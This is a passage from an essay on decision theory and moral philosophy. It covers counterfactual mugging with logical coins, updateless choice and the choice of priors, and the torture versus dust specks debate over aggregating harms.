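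Meacham thinks the principle is false. He compares it with an excuse people have made for CDT in the case of a man who must choose between two cities, knowing that Death has very probably predicted his choice and is waiting in the city he will choose. Whichever city he leans towards, the other looks better. If he could decide by tossing a coin that Death could not predict, he would have a 50% chance of surviving and the instability would go away, but he has no such coin. Likewise, saying that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself describes a different and easier situation.

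He does accept a weaker principle, that a theory is not at fault for failing to avoid a bad result if no decision rule could avoid it without binding. But Eve's disaster is avoidable without binding. Meacham describes a rule called cohesive decision theory, which is very close to updateless choice but uses the agent's initial desires as well as her initial probabilities. It requires no willpower, foresight or earlier plan, so it applies even to someone who hears of Omega's bet only after the toss. Under its evidential version, that person should pay.

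Meacham acknowledges that the rule has drawbacks. For example, an alcoholic may enjoy the atmosphere of her local bar but expect to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the cohesive rule she should go, even though she will probably drink once she is there. A sophisticated chooser would take that into account and stay at home.

The 2024 defence of updating responds to a similar problem in the spirit of the Binding Principle. Scientists toss a coin on Sunday and put a woman called Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember an earlier waking. Suppose that, in round numbers, she is offered a bet on Sunday that wins her $17 on heads and loses her $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she is offered another bet that loses her $19 on heads and wins her $6 on tails.

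The Sunday bet has an expected value of $1.50. On waking, Beauty gives tails a probability of 2/3, because tails produces twice as many wakings. If she follows EDT, she also assumes she will make the same choice each time, so tails would bring her $12. The second bet then seems worth (−19 + 2 × 12) / 3, or about $1.67. But if she accepts every bet, she loses $2 whichever way the coin lands.

According to the post, Beauty should commit on Sunday to taking only the first bet, if she can. If she cannot, the certain loss does not show that she is wrong to accept the second bet when she wakes, because by then she is no longer choosing between combinations of bets. Meacham's objection applies here too, since a rule that compared whole strategies would have saved her the $2 without any commitment.

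Even if Meacham is right, the case for following the earlier policy is weaker with Omega than with Eve or Beauty. Eve and Beauty end up worse off than they could have been, whatever happens, as do people who refuse in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, but someone who refuses Omega after tails does not. If we reject the Binding Principle, counterintuitive results count against a theory even when they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. But many people find paying in counterfactual mugging counterintuitive, and Nesov himself wrote that after tails "it seems absurd to give up your $100".

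## Coins whose result could have been calculated

The case for paying Omega relies partly on the idea that the coin could have landed heads. In September 2009 Nesov tested this idea in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* by replacing the coin with a fact of arithmetic. Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and asks for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid on an even digit. But no digit of pi could have been different, so the world in which you collect the prize is impossible.

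### Uncertainty about mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that logic settles, such as the result of a long calculation you have not done. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10^100th digit of pi. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, although when Yuan wrote, no one had proved whether they all occur equally often in the long run. Five of the ten are even, so an even digit gets a probability of one half.

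If you have not worked out the 10,000th digit, the calculation is the same as for the coin, and paying is again the better policy by $4,950. Once you know that the digit is 8, paying only loses you $100.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow that probability of one half, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, and who follows the theory perfectly, must already be certain that the digit is 8. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) suspected for this reason that the right treatment of logical uncertainty is not fully Bayesian. Another replied that one half is consistent with what a person knows before doing the calculation. Even so, someone better at calculating would never have assigned it, whereas arithmetic alone can't tell you how a physical coin will land.

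### Supposing that the digit was different

When the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what you would have done if it had been even. Nesov illustrates this with the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and an agent whose program calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. If Omega ran the program unchanged, the agent would pay, but Omega wouldn't learn how she responds to even digits. Omega therefore replaces the program's check for an odd digit with the answer "false" and runs the rest. The edited program pays nothing, so she doesn't get the prize.

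One commenter asked what Omega would do if the "coin" were the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, since Omega would then have to work out how the agent would behave if 0 were odd. The commenter concluded that such questions have no objective answer, even for pi, because the result depends on how Omega edits the agent's program. There is an objective answer to what the agent would do if told that the digit was even, because Omega can feed that message to the unaltered program. Nesov replied that the digit enters the agent's reasoning at one identifiable place, while the evenness of small numbers enters it almost everywhere. He thought that editing the evenness of 0 would therefore be much harder, but still meaningful.

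Omega can tell her a false digit, but if she checks it, Omega has to tamper with her calculation as well. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes how the tampering could spread in an agent whose beliefs draw on all of mathematics. To maintain one false digit, Omega must falsify whatever is connected with it, and then whatever is connected with that, until it is lying about everything. Schwarz finds a similar gap in functional decision theory. An agent following the theory supposes that a mathematical function has an output it does not have, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate probabilities under that supposition.

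In the 2012 discussion, someone suggested comparing the lengths of proofs. A false statement implies everything, so if the digit is odd, you can prove both "if the digit is even, she pays" and "if the digit is even, she refuses". One proof might take a few lines about her program, while the other has to go through the whole calculation of pi. Omega would believe the statement with the shorter proof. Someone objected that this seems to penalise her if the digit itself has a very short proof. The reply was that a digit so easy to calculate hardly counts as a coin, because an agent who could work it out in advance would never have wanted to commit to paying.

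Nesov also offered a reading in which the digits of pi stay the same. If Omega chooses which digit to use at random, it might have chosen digit 10,001 instead of digit 10,000. In a later thread, a commenter argued similarly that about half of all logical coins land heads, so an agent does well on average by paying every time. Another replied that the agent would then be cooperating with people who face other digits, which is a different problem. The difficulty remains for anyone who cares only about the bet on this digit.

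### A slow calculator that writes a fast one

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying even when the agent can prove that the digit is even. Suppose an AI cannot yet calculate the millionth digit of pi, and has to write a program that will face Omega later with as much computing power as it needs. The AI receives whatever the program earns, and chooses only whether the program should pay if asked. This amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each result a probability of one half will accept. Its program will then pay even after proving that the digit is even, which is like paying $100 because 2 + 2 = 4.

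This is the old argument about precommitment, with a calculation in place of an observation. If the argument is sound, an updateless agent needs a logical prior, meaning a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements, and she must keep using those probabilities after she learns which statements are true. She would then have to accept deals that benefit impossible worlds.

Some readers saw no reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. One imagined an ordinary fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. If you would open the safe as soon as you solved the problem, not knowing what is inside feels just like not knowing the answer. Another reader, who was inclined to refuse to pay, thought there was an important difference, because an updateless agent learns from an ordinary observation which of the worlds on her list she is in, but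 can learn from a proof that some of those worlds should never have been on the list.

An agent can be updateless about a digit and still calculate it. Suppose someone will give you $100 if you correctly say whether the digit is odd or even, and will charge you $100 if you are wrong. Guessing earns nothing on average, while the policy of calculating first earns $100 either way. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) looks for one procedure that will calculate the digit for this bet and still pay Omega.

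The solution in the notes gives weight to several sets of axioms, such as arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of these is contradictory, but finding the contradiction would take a very long proof. The agent chooses a program to run, possibly one that calculates the digit first. It estimates what each program would earn by sampling random proofs from each set of axioms about the consequences of running that program. This gives the right answers only if the axioms are weighted suitably, and the agent has to inherit the weights from its creators.

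### How far back to go

Choosing a prior can be difficult even without any mathematics. In July 2009 the LessWrong user MBlume posted *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, about an urn that holds either a red or a blue marble. If the marble is blue, Omega asks you for 1,000 units of utility. If it is red, Omega gives you 1,000 units, but only if you would have paid had it been blue. You have studied the urn for years, and your probability estimate has gone up and down. There is also a prediction market on the question. MBlume asked which of these probabilities you should use.

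If r is the probability of red, the policy of paying is worth 1,000r − 1,000(1 − r), which is positive only when r is above 0.5. Suppose your estimate of r was 0.4 in March and 0.7 in June. You should then refuse according to your March estimate but pay according to your June estimate. With Nesov's stakes, both estimates favor paying, because a $10,000 prize justifies a $100 payment whenever the probability of the prize is above 1/101, or about 1%.

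One reader thought you should use all the information you have. But that includes Omega's report that the marble is blue, which would always lead you to refuse. To avoid this, you would have to ignore that report and anything you learned by looking in the urn afterwards, while keeping your other evidence. Nobody in the thread gave a general rule for deciding which evidence to ignore.

With logical coins, an agent can go back much further. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (March 2012), Dai imagines a paperclip-maker that cares only about paperclips and a staple-maker that cares only about staples. Omega has calculated that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and has therefore given the paperclip-maker control of a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, the staple-maker would have controlled a universe that could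 produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The staple-maker now asks for control, arguing that both would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit. The swap would have given the paperclip-maker a 50% chance of 10^20 paperclips instead of a 50% chance of 10^10.

Dai asks whether this reasoning extends to a deal the agent would have made before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2. Nesov first answered that the paperclip-maker should keep control, since both agents know the digit and can use it to choose a joint plan. He was then asked about an agent that could rewrite itself before it could calculate the digit. Such an agent seems to have strong reason to make itself hand over control. After changing his mind several times, Nesov wrote that he no longer knew the correct decision.

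The agent's beliefs from just before the calculation give each result the usual probability of one half. Before she learned arithmetic, she may have had no opinion about pi, and may have given some probability to 1 + 1 = 3. If that probability was above 1%, acting on those beliefs would require her to pay an Omega who asked for $100 because 1 + 1 = 2. Her earliest beliefs may have been wrong about many other things too.

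Demski proposed a compromise in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent thinks for a short time, chooses a policy using its beliefs at that point, and lets its later thinking guide what it does within the policy. It pays Omega if the digit is too hard to calculate in that short time. If the agent thinks for less time before choosing, it also pays on easier digits, but it chooses its policy with cruder beliefs. In Demski's words, "you have to accept crazier possibilities". He called the method a dirty trick, because it offers no principle for deciding how long to think before choosing.

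### What a bad prior can cost

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), a post about updateless decision theory, Demski imagines an Omega who returns every week with the same coin flip, which landed tails, and asks for another $100 each time. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week that it predicted a payment. Under the original prior, each week's payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent never stops paying. After ten years she has paid about $52,000. If Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, she makes all these payments for the sake of gains in a world that she can prove to be impossible.

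Paying forever may still be right if one half was a reasonable prior. Demski's Lizard World shows what happens when the prior is badly wrong. An agent starts out thinking she is equally likely to end up on Earth or in a world of lizards who reward people for updating. Suppose, for example, that the lizards would give $1,000,000 to anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega, and that on Earth Omega will offer her 100 bets, each with a new coin.

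| Policy | Average gain on Earth | Gain in Lizard World | Expected gain under her prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega | $495,000 | $0 | $247,500 |
| Refuse Omega | $0 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |

She refuses all 100 bets and gives up $495,000 on average, even though she can see that she is on Earth and there may be no lizards anywhere. More evidence will not help, because she already knows where she is and chose her policy without using that knowledge.

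Lizard World raises the same difficulty as No-mega, the rival predictor who rewards refusers. Demski's answer to No-mega in 2019 was that a decision problem should come with its own prior. But a real agent has to learn what problem she is facing, which is the subject of the 2024 post. He suggests that she might make each decision using her beliefs from some earlier time, and keep moving that time forward. With a delay of one year, she would pay on the repeated coin for about a year, losing $5,200, and then stop. She would still pay whenever Omega tossed a new coin, because her beliefs from a year earlier gave it even odds.

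An obvious objection is that an agent who expects to update later has a reason to rewrite herself so that she won't. Demski answers that nobody has proved that updateless agents would want to stay as they are, and that one with foolish early beliefs might, out of ignorance, rewrite herself. He does not insist on the delayed rule. His more basic argument is that people are still finding out which prior they endorse, so locking one in would be strange.

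### Possibilities nobody foresaw

An early prior may also leave out some situations altogether. *Embedded Agency* says that updateless choice "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations".

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin compare two ways for an updateless agent to respond when she thinks of a new possibility. A closed-minded agent sticks to her plan. An open-minded agent asks what prior she should have had at the start if she had thought of everything she can think of now, then follows whichever policy still open to her is best under that prior.

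Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Alice's opponent predicts her policy and moves first. A normal opponent will swerve if he expects her to drive on no matter what he does, but will drive on if he expects her to swerve in response. Alice gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. She plans to drive on no matter what, expecting him to swerve. Then he drives on, and it occurs to her that he may be crazy and drive on whatever he predicts she will do.

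A closed-minded Alice also drives on, and crashes. Suppose an open-minded Alice thinks she should have given the crazy type a probability of one half. Always driving on would then have been worth −5, and swerving when he drives on −1, so she swerves. She would swerve whenever that probability was above 1/10.

The drawback is that a normal opponent can foresee this and deliberately drive on, so that Alice thinks of the crazy type and swerves. She then gets −1, when stubbornness would have got her 0. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be optimal under the revised prior and also always avoid this kind of exploitation, and they prefer optimality. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that nothing is lost in expectation under the prior Alice now thinks she should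 have had.

Philosophers disagree about how much of this requires a departure from ordinary probability theory. Many think that orthodox Bayesians cannot handle new possibilities, because they would need a catch-all proposition such as "something I have not thought of". De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that this objection fails and that the orthodox view is well suited to such cases. But even if Alice had given the catch-all a probability, she could not have worked out the result of driving on if it were true, so she would still have had to reconsider her policy.

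Nesov's victim, who first hears of Omega after the coin has landed, can also use the open-minded rule. If she decides that she should have given such a bet even odds at the start, she pays. But once someone mentions No-mega and the lizards, she must also decide how likely she should have thought they were at the start, and whether she pays will depend on her answer.

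## Torture against 3^^^3 dust specks

Both outcomes in the dust-speck puzzle are certain, so the only question is which is worse. Unlike counterfactual mugging, the puzzle involves no predictor, coin or choice of prior.

Yudkowsky posted *Torture vs. Dust Specks* on 30 October 2007. He looked for the mildest bad thing that can happen to someone and chose a dust speck that irritates the eye for a fraction of a second, just long enough for the person to notice it before blinking it away. He asked readers to choose between one such speck for each of 3^^^3 people and fifty years of torture for one person, given that neither would happen to the reader.

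Readers soon pointed out that among so many people a speck would make somebody crash a car. Yudkowsky answered in January 2008 that he had ruled out such consequences, so the only harm from the specks is the irritation. The post doesn't quite say so, but the puzzle would be uninteresting otherwise, because the specks would then cause a vast number of deaths.

Yudkowsky called the answer obvious without saying what it was. After 26 comments, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that it was torture, all else equal, and wondered why nobody else had said so. Two commenters thought they already had. Yudkowsky later revealed that he agreed with Hanson. Most other commenters chose the specks. Some thought torture was different in kind from irritation, or that a harm is worse when one person bears all of it. A few distrusted any answer, including their own, to a question about a number this large.

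Others counted a speck as no harm at all, and 3^^^3 times zero is zero. Yudkowsky asked the people who preferred the specks whether they would pay a penny to prevent all of them, and one said no. That answer is consistent with counting a speck as harmless, but the same question arises if we replace the speck with the mildest thing that is bad, perhaps a stubbed toe.

### Adding up the specks

The simplest argument for choosing the torture assumes that harms to different people add up. If each speck has badness s and the torture has badness T, both finite and above zero, then N specks are worse than the torture whenever N is greater than T/s.

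A commenter in *How bad is the torture option?* made a rough estimate of how many dust specks would be as bad as fifty years of torture, assuming that people have ten experiences a second and that a moment of torture is 2^19, or 524,288, times as bad as a speck. Fifty years is about 1.6 billion seconds, or 16 billion moments (the comment's figure is off by a factor of ten). The torture would then be as bad as 8 × 10^15 specks, or about a million for each person now alive. These guesses could be wrong by a factor of 10^1,000,000 and 3^^^3 specks would still be worse. Anyone who prefers the specks therefore has to object to adding up the harms rather than to the estimates.

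Even if harms add across people, a speck can be worse for someone who has already had many. One commenter compared one person getting ten specks a second for an hour with 36,000 people getting one each, and thought the first was probably worse, which seems right. But this is only a reason to set T, the badness of the torture, high, and the argument already allows T to be any finite number. Yudkowsky thought that if anything the torture should count for less than its length suggests, because a person may get used to it, whereas each speck hits a different person.

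Perhaps the total harm grows less than proportionally with the number of people harmed. Another commenter suggested ranking the harms from worst to mildest, dividing the nth harm by n², and adding the results. The total for 3^^^3 specks then stays below 1.65 times the badness of one speck, so the torture is worse. A serious objection is that the same formula makes the agony of 10 billion people less bad than agony that is 0.002% more intense for 100,000 people.

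In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* (2008), Yudkowsky defends simply adding up value across people by arguing that the value of saving a life here does not depend on how many people are alive on the far side of the universe. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog applies this argument to a series in which the first speck has a badness of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on. The total never exceeds 2, but only because an irritated eye is treated as less bad when strangers in distant galaxies have irritated eyes too.

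### Nobody feels the total

A common objection to adding up the harm from the specks is that they land on separate people. One reader of *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* replied that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are a trillion isolated events, which never combine into one large pain. The torture victim feels all of the agony, while nobody else feels more than a speck. Philosophers call the underlying idea the separateness of persons. On this view, a pleasant evening can make up for your own unpleasant morning but not for somebody else's.

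A million tortures are clearly worse than one, even though nobody feels the total of a million tortures. More victims can therefore make an outcome worse without anyone experiencing the sum. Nobody feels the total of the dust specks either, so an objector who relies on the separateness of persons has to explain why it prevents us from adding specks but not from adding tortures.

One could refuse to add in either case and always give priority to the worst-off person, a rule called leximin. In an example from *Partial aggregation's utility monster*, A faces a million years of torture and B faces 999,999 years. Leximin favours sparing A one second over sparing B all 999,999 years.

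The philosopher T. M. Scanlon looked for a less extreme view. His theory is a form of contractualism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as treating people according to principles they could not reasonably reject. Each person objects on her own behalf, so we compare complaints individually instead of adding them together. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006) quotes Scanlon's best-known example. Jones is lying in the transmitter room of a television station with equipment on his arm. His hand is mashed, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Freeing him means turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits.

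Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. Bertram doubted that football fans would agree. Still, many people share Scanlon's verdict, and the difficulty of imagining a huge number can't explain it here, because a World Cup audience is only a few hundred million.

Yet contractualists usually want to save five lives over one, which seems to require counting lives. A popular compromise is partial aggregation, under which the number of people matters only when the harms are roughly similar in seriousness. *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation* (Zhang 2024) defends a version that starts from individual complaints. On this kind of view, Jones's shocks outweigh any number of interrupted matches, but many broken legs might outweigh a death. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon writes that it may well have been a mistake to develop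 a specific moral theory, as he did, from the idea of justifiability to others.

### From torture to a speck in small steps

Another argument for torture doesn't require a formula for adding up harms, and it also challenges partial aggregation. Norcross (1997) used it in *Comparing Harms* to argue that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, should accept killing an innocent person if that would spare enough people an hour's mild headache. Enough headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on through mutilation to death. If each comparison is correct and "worse than" is transitive, then enough headaches are worse than a death.

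Bentham's Bulldog runs the chain the other way, starting with one torture victim. It would surely be worse if the torture were very slightly milder but 100,000 people suffered it. The same change is then made for each of those 100,000 people, and so on until the pain is no worse than that of a dust speck. The essay's first premise, replacement, is that things get worse when a harm becomes a tiny bit milder but 100,000 times as many people suffer it. The second, transitivity, is that if A is worse than B, which is in turn worse than C, A must also be worse than C.

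| Steps | People affected at the end |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 16 | 10^80, about the number of atoms in the observable universe |
| 1 million | 10^(5 million) |
| 1 billion | 10^(5 billion) |
| about 728 billion | 3^^4 |

Even a billion steps would need only 10^(5 billion) people, far fewer than 3^^4, which is only the fourth stage in building 3^^^3. If the steps only shortened the fifty years of torture, each would remove less than two seconds. In January 2008, Yudkowsky gave a similar chain in which each group suffers for one second less than the group before but is a googol (10^100) times as large. Reducing the torture to one second this way would need about 10^(158 billion) people, still fewer than 3^^4.

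These smaller totals also help answer the objection that 3^^^3 different people could not exist. A brain has a finite number of possible states, so nearly all of the 3^^^3 people would be exact duplicates, and perhaps a duplicate's speck should not count again. But if a brain were only 86 billion neurons, each either on or off, it would have about 10^(26 billion) states. Most of those would not be states of a person with a dust speck in her eye, but a billion-step chain requires only one in 10^(21 billion) to be.

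Replacement is also much weaker than additivity. Suppose the badness of a harm grows only with the square root of the number of people who suffer it. Multiplying the number of victims by 100,000 then makes the harm about 316 times worse, which easily makes up for a slight drop in intensity. If badness grows with the logarithm of the number, some steps need a multiplier larger than 100,000, but 3^^^3 is easily large enough to allow for that. A rule under which the total levels off, such as dividing the nth victim's harm by n², blocks the argument by making Replacement false, usually as early as the second step.

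A chain of comparisons must also reach its intended endpoint. Norcross says that for every misfortune short of the worst, there is a worse one that enough cases of the lesser can outweigh. John Broome pointed out that a premise of this kind is too weak, because the increases in severity might shrink, as in 1, 1.5, 1.75, and never reach 2. Bentham's Bulldog avoids this problem with an example whose steps are all the same size. It compares one person in water at 200 degrees with 100 people at 199.99 degrees, then those 100 with 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees. If water at 110 degrees is merely uncomfortable, the chain reaches mere discomfort in 9,000 steps, with 10^18,000 people in the water.

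### A line between neighbouring harms

People who prefer the specks and accept transitivity must say that some step in the chain from torture to specks does not make things worse. They usually give torture lexical priority over specks, so that no number of specks can outweigh it. But then some harm in the chain must be one that no number of very slightly milder harms can outweigh. For example, putting one person in water at 150 degrees might have to be worse than putting any number of people in water at 149.99 degrees.

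Bentham's Bulldog makes this harder to accept by varying how long the pain lasts. The argument starts with one person who has a pain just above the line for ten minutes. It seems worse if 100,000 people have the same pain for nine minutes and 59 seconds, and worse again if 100,000 times as many have it for nine minutes and 58 seconds. Repeating this step eventually leaves each person with one second of the pain. The final step replaces each of those seconds with ten minutes of a pain just below the line. If that is worse too, enough pains below the line outweigh the one above it. A defender of the line must also reject one of these steps.

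A reader of the essay observed that sharp lines exist in nature, since a trillion radio waves will never dislodge an electron but a single gamma ray can. The reader also argued that specks and torture act on different nerve fibres, and that only torture activates the brain's circuits for agony. This is a fair answer to anyone who finds sharp lines absurd in themselves, but it seems to put the line in the wrong place. Stubbed toes and sprained ankles also activate pain fibres, so enough stubbed toes might still outweigh fifty years of torture, and few people who choose the specks would welcome that conclusion. People who add up specks also claim only that the specks together could be as bad as agony, not that they combine into it.

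A more natural place for the line is between harms that wreck a life and harms that do not. In *Headaches, Lives and Value*, the philosopher Dale Dorsey defends a related view of headaches and deaths, and argues that his version survives objections often thought devastating. But torture can wreck a life to different degrees. If 50 years of torture wrecks a life and one minute does not, then either the boundary falls at a particular second in between or it is vague. Norcross thinks vagueness is little help, because there will still be a first case that no longer definitely belongs with the terrible harms. Anyone who believes in the line then has to doubt Replacement at that step.

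Yudkowsky objects to lexical priority for a different reason, arguing that the lesser harms would never influence a decision. He credits the computer scientist Peter Norvig with a comparison to Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose First Law forbids them to let humans come to harm. If that law had strict priority, the other laws would never influence a robot's behaviour, since every option affects somebody's safety a little.

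Specks and torture might instead be incomparable, meaning that neither is worse and they are not equally bad. Norcross replies that this would not support those who want to rule out killing to prevent headaches. Both choices would be permissible if an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, and both would be wrong if an act must be at least as good as every alternative.

### Giving up transitivity

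Stuart Rachels devised an argument that "better than" is not transitive, and Larry Temkin developed it in a 1996 paper that Norcross discusses. In the argument, a very long life, A, contains two years of excruciating torture. Life B has four years of pain that is almost as bad, life C has eight years of something slightly milder, and so on to life Y, which has a mildly annoying hangnail for about 33 million years. Each life seems worse than the one before. Yet Temkin judges that Y is better than A, because no duration of hangnail pain could be as bad as two years of torture. All the pain belongs to one person, so the separateness of persons has no bearing on this version.

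Temkin explains his judgment with a scale on which two years of torture might score 7 out of 10 for badness, while a hangnail can never score more than 1, however long it lasts. Norcross points out that this does not fit the rest of the argument. If A, the life with two years of torture, scores 7 and each later life is worse than the one before, then every later life must score above 7, including the one with the hangnail.

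Norcross also distrusts the comparison of A with Y, because nobody can imagine 33 million years. Two years is about the same fraction of that span as two and a half minutes is of an ordinary lifetime. He offers instead a comparison built from smaller judgments. Lisa has two years of torture and 998 good years, and her life is worth living overall. Bart has a hangnail throughout his life, which is just long enough to be as good as hers, say 100 years. Now extend both lives. Lisa gets 10,000 more good years, and Bart gets 10,900 more with his hangnail, the extra 900 making up for the slight discomfort. Each part of Lisa's life is as good as the matching part of Bart's, so the whole lives seem equally good. But both last 11,000 years, and by Temkin's principle Bart's must be better. A defender of Temkin can answer that the value of a life is not the sum of the values of its parts, but that means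 giving up another plausible idea.

Intransitive preferences also cause practical problems. Suppose you prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with B, you would pay a penny to swap it for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. You would then have B again and be three cents poorer. Norcross describes a runaway trolley whose driver can choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion mild headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then whichever he chooses, another option would have been better. Partial aggregation produces the same cycle if neighbouring harms are similar enough for numbers to count but the most and least severe harms are not. Contractualists may find this less troubling, because their theory is about which acts we can justify and need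 not rank outcomes, but they still have to say what the driver should do.

Bentham's Bulldog adds the philosopher Theron Pummer's point that giving up transitivity does not get rid of sharp lines. Enough cases of slightly milder torture would be worse than the original torture, but anyone who chooses the specks must hold that no number of specks would be. So somewhere on the chain there are two neighbouring harms where enough cases of the worse one would outweigh the original torture, but no number of cases of the milder one would. This line is easier to accept than the earlier one, since enough cases of the milder harm can still outweigh the worse one. But it is still odd that so small a difference should decide whether any number of cases could outweigh the torture.

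### Whether anyone can judge numbers this large

Yudkowsky thinks people choose the specks mainly because of scope insensitivity, the tendency to ignore how many people or things are at stake. In the studies he cites, people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one, and the same amount to save 50,000 lives as 5,000. In an Israeli study, people gave far more towards treating one sick child than towards treating a group of eight that included the child, although the sum needed was the same. Someone who barely feels the difference between 5,000 and 50,000 lives cannot feel the size of 3^^^3.

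This is a good reason to give the intuition less weight, but it doesn't supply an opposing intuition. Some people who choose the specks also aren't trying to estimate a total. One commenter likened the puzzle to asking how many biscuits equal one steak and then accusing anyone who answers "no number" of scope insensitivity.

The same doubt applies to the judgments behind Replacement, since most of the steps compare crowds too large for anyone to picture. I think the doubt is weaker here, because we only need to see that making a crowd 100,000 times larger outweighs a barely noticeable difference, whatever the crowd's initial size.

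Still, a single wrong step would defeat the argument that the specks are worse than the torture. Someone who gave each of a million steps a 99.999% chance of being right would expect about ten of them to be wrong. Because the steps all rest on the same idea, though, they are probably more likely to be all right or all wrong together than this calculation suggests.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that when a principle conflicts with our intuition about a case, we should usually keep the principle. If our intuitions are right 90% of the time, a true principle that covers 100 cases will seem wrong in ten of them, so one or two counterexamples should not worry us. This argument treats all intuitions as equally reliable, but many people are surer that the torture is worse than they are of any principle. The essay also names Michael Huemer, Dustin Crummett and Philip Swenson as philosophers without utilitarian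 sympathies who side with Yudkowsky.

How people weigh small benefits against deaths in ordinary cases may be better evidence than their feelings about 3^^^3. Norcross observes that a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, yet most people see no duty to impose one, although they would lose only convenience. He argues that it makes no difference that we cannot tell which of the dead a lower limit would have saved, just as a governor who bombs a ruined city does wrong even without knowing who is still alive there. The economist Alex Tabarrok used a similar argument in *Headaches* (2006), a year before Yudkowsky's post, when he and Tyler Cowen disagreed over whether one agonising death could be worth a second's headache relief for billions. Tabarrok said it could, because coal miners already die horribly to provide other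 people with electric light.

Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, calls Norcross's analogy dubious. One obvious difference is that drivers share both the convenience and the danger, and miners take their jobs for pay, whereas Yudkowsky's victim gets nothing in return for fifty years of torture. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, therefore has a more promising argument for the same conclusion, in which everyone who would avoid a headache accepts a tiny risk of death.

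## Dust specks restated as small risks

Norcross's later argument concerns five million people, each about to have a moderate headache for a day. He thinks it would be better for each of them to run a one-in-a-million risk of death instead, much as people accept a small risk of death when they drive to the pharmacy for painkillers. Dougherty (2013) sets out the rest of the reasoning in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*. If all five million run the risk, five of them will die on average, and there is less than a 1% chance that nobody will. One certain death is better than having all of them run that risk, so it is also better than five million headaches. The same approach turns the dust specks into a choice between gambles.

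### A lottery for the victim

Suppose someone will draw the torture victim at random from the 3^^^3 people who would otherwise get the specks. Each of them then faces either a certain speck or a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of fifty years of torture. If a speck is a loss of 1 unit of utility and the torture is a loss of T, each person's expected loss from the lottery is T/3^^^3, which is less than 1 unless T is at least 3^^^3.

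This version also offers a way to measure T instead of guessing it. If a person would accept at most a one in 10^16 risk of torture to avoid a speck, then torture is 10^16 times as bad for her as a speck. If she would accept at most a one in a googol risk, it is a googol times as bad. Either way, she should much prefer the lottery.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that people already accept far worse odds of torture to avoid a speck. Most people would blink to keep a speck out of their eye. But a person with her eyes shut is very slightly easier to kidnap, so an extra blink raises her chance of being kidnapped and tortured for fifty years. The increase is minute, but surely larger than 1 in 3^^^3. If she prefers the blink to the speck, and a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of torture to the blink, she should prefer that chance of torture to the speck.

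Blinking may change the risk too little for anyone to measure. One participant thought such changes should count as zero, but then the lottery's risk should count as zero too. Another objected that if the argument were right, a planet of 3^^^3 people would have kidnappings every day. Such a planet would indeed have them. If an extra blink adds only a 10^−100 chance of torture, one blink each by 3^^^3 people leads to about 3^^^3/10^100 additional tortures. Anyone who would give all these people specks to spare a single victim should therefore want much more strongly to stop them blinking.

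### From each person's risk to the overall verdict

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, quotes a short version of the argument by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. If the risk is small enough, everyone is better off with it than with a speck, so we should choose it for them. Spelled out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Each of the 3^^^3 people has the same chance of being the victim.
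2. For each of them, that chance is better than a certain speck.
3. A prospect that is better for everyone is better overall.
4. Torturing a particular person is no worse than torturing someone chosen by lot.

The principle about prospects that are better for everyone is part of Ex-Ante Pareto, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) call it in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. "Ex ante" means before anyone knows how the gamble turns out. The principle concerns what is good for each person, which may differ from what she would choose. One reader of Bentham's Bulldog pointed out that almost anyone would accept a speck to spare a stranger from torture. That choice is generous, but it doesn't make the speck good for the person who gets it.

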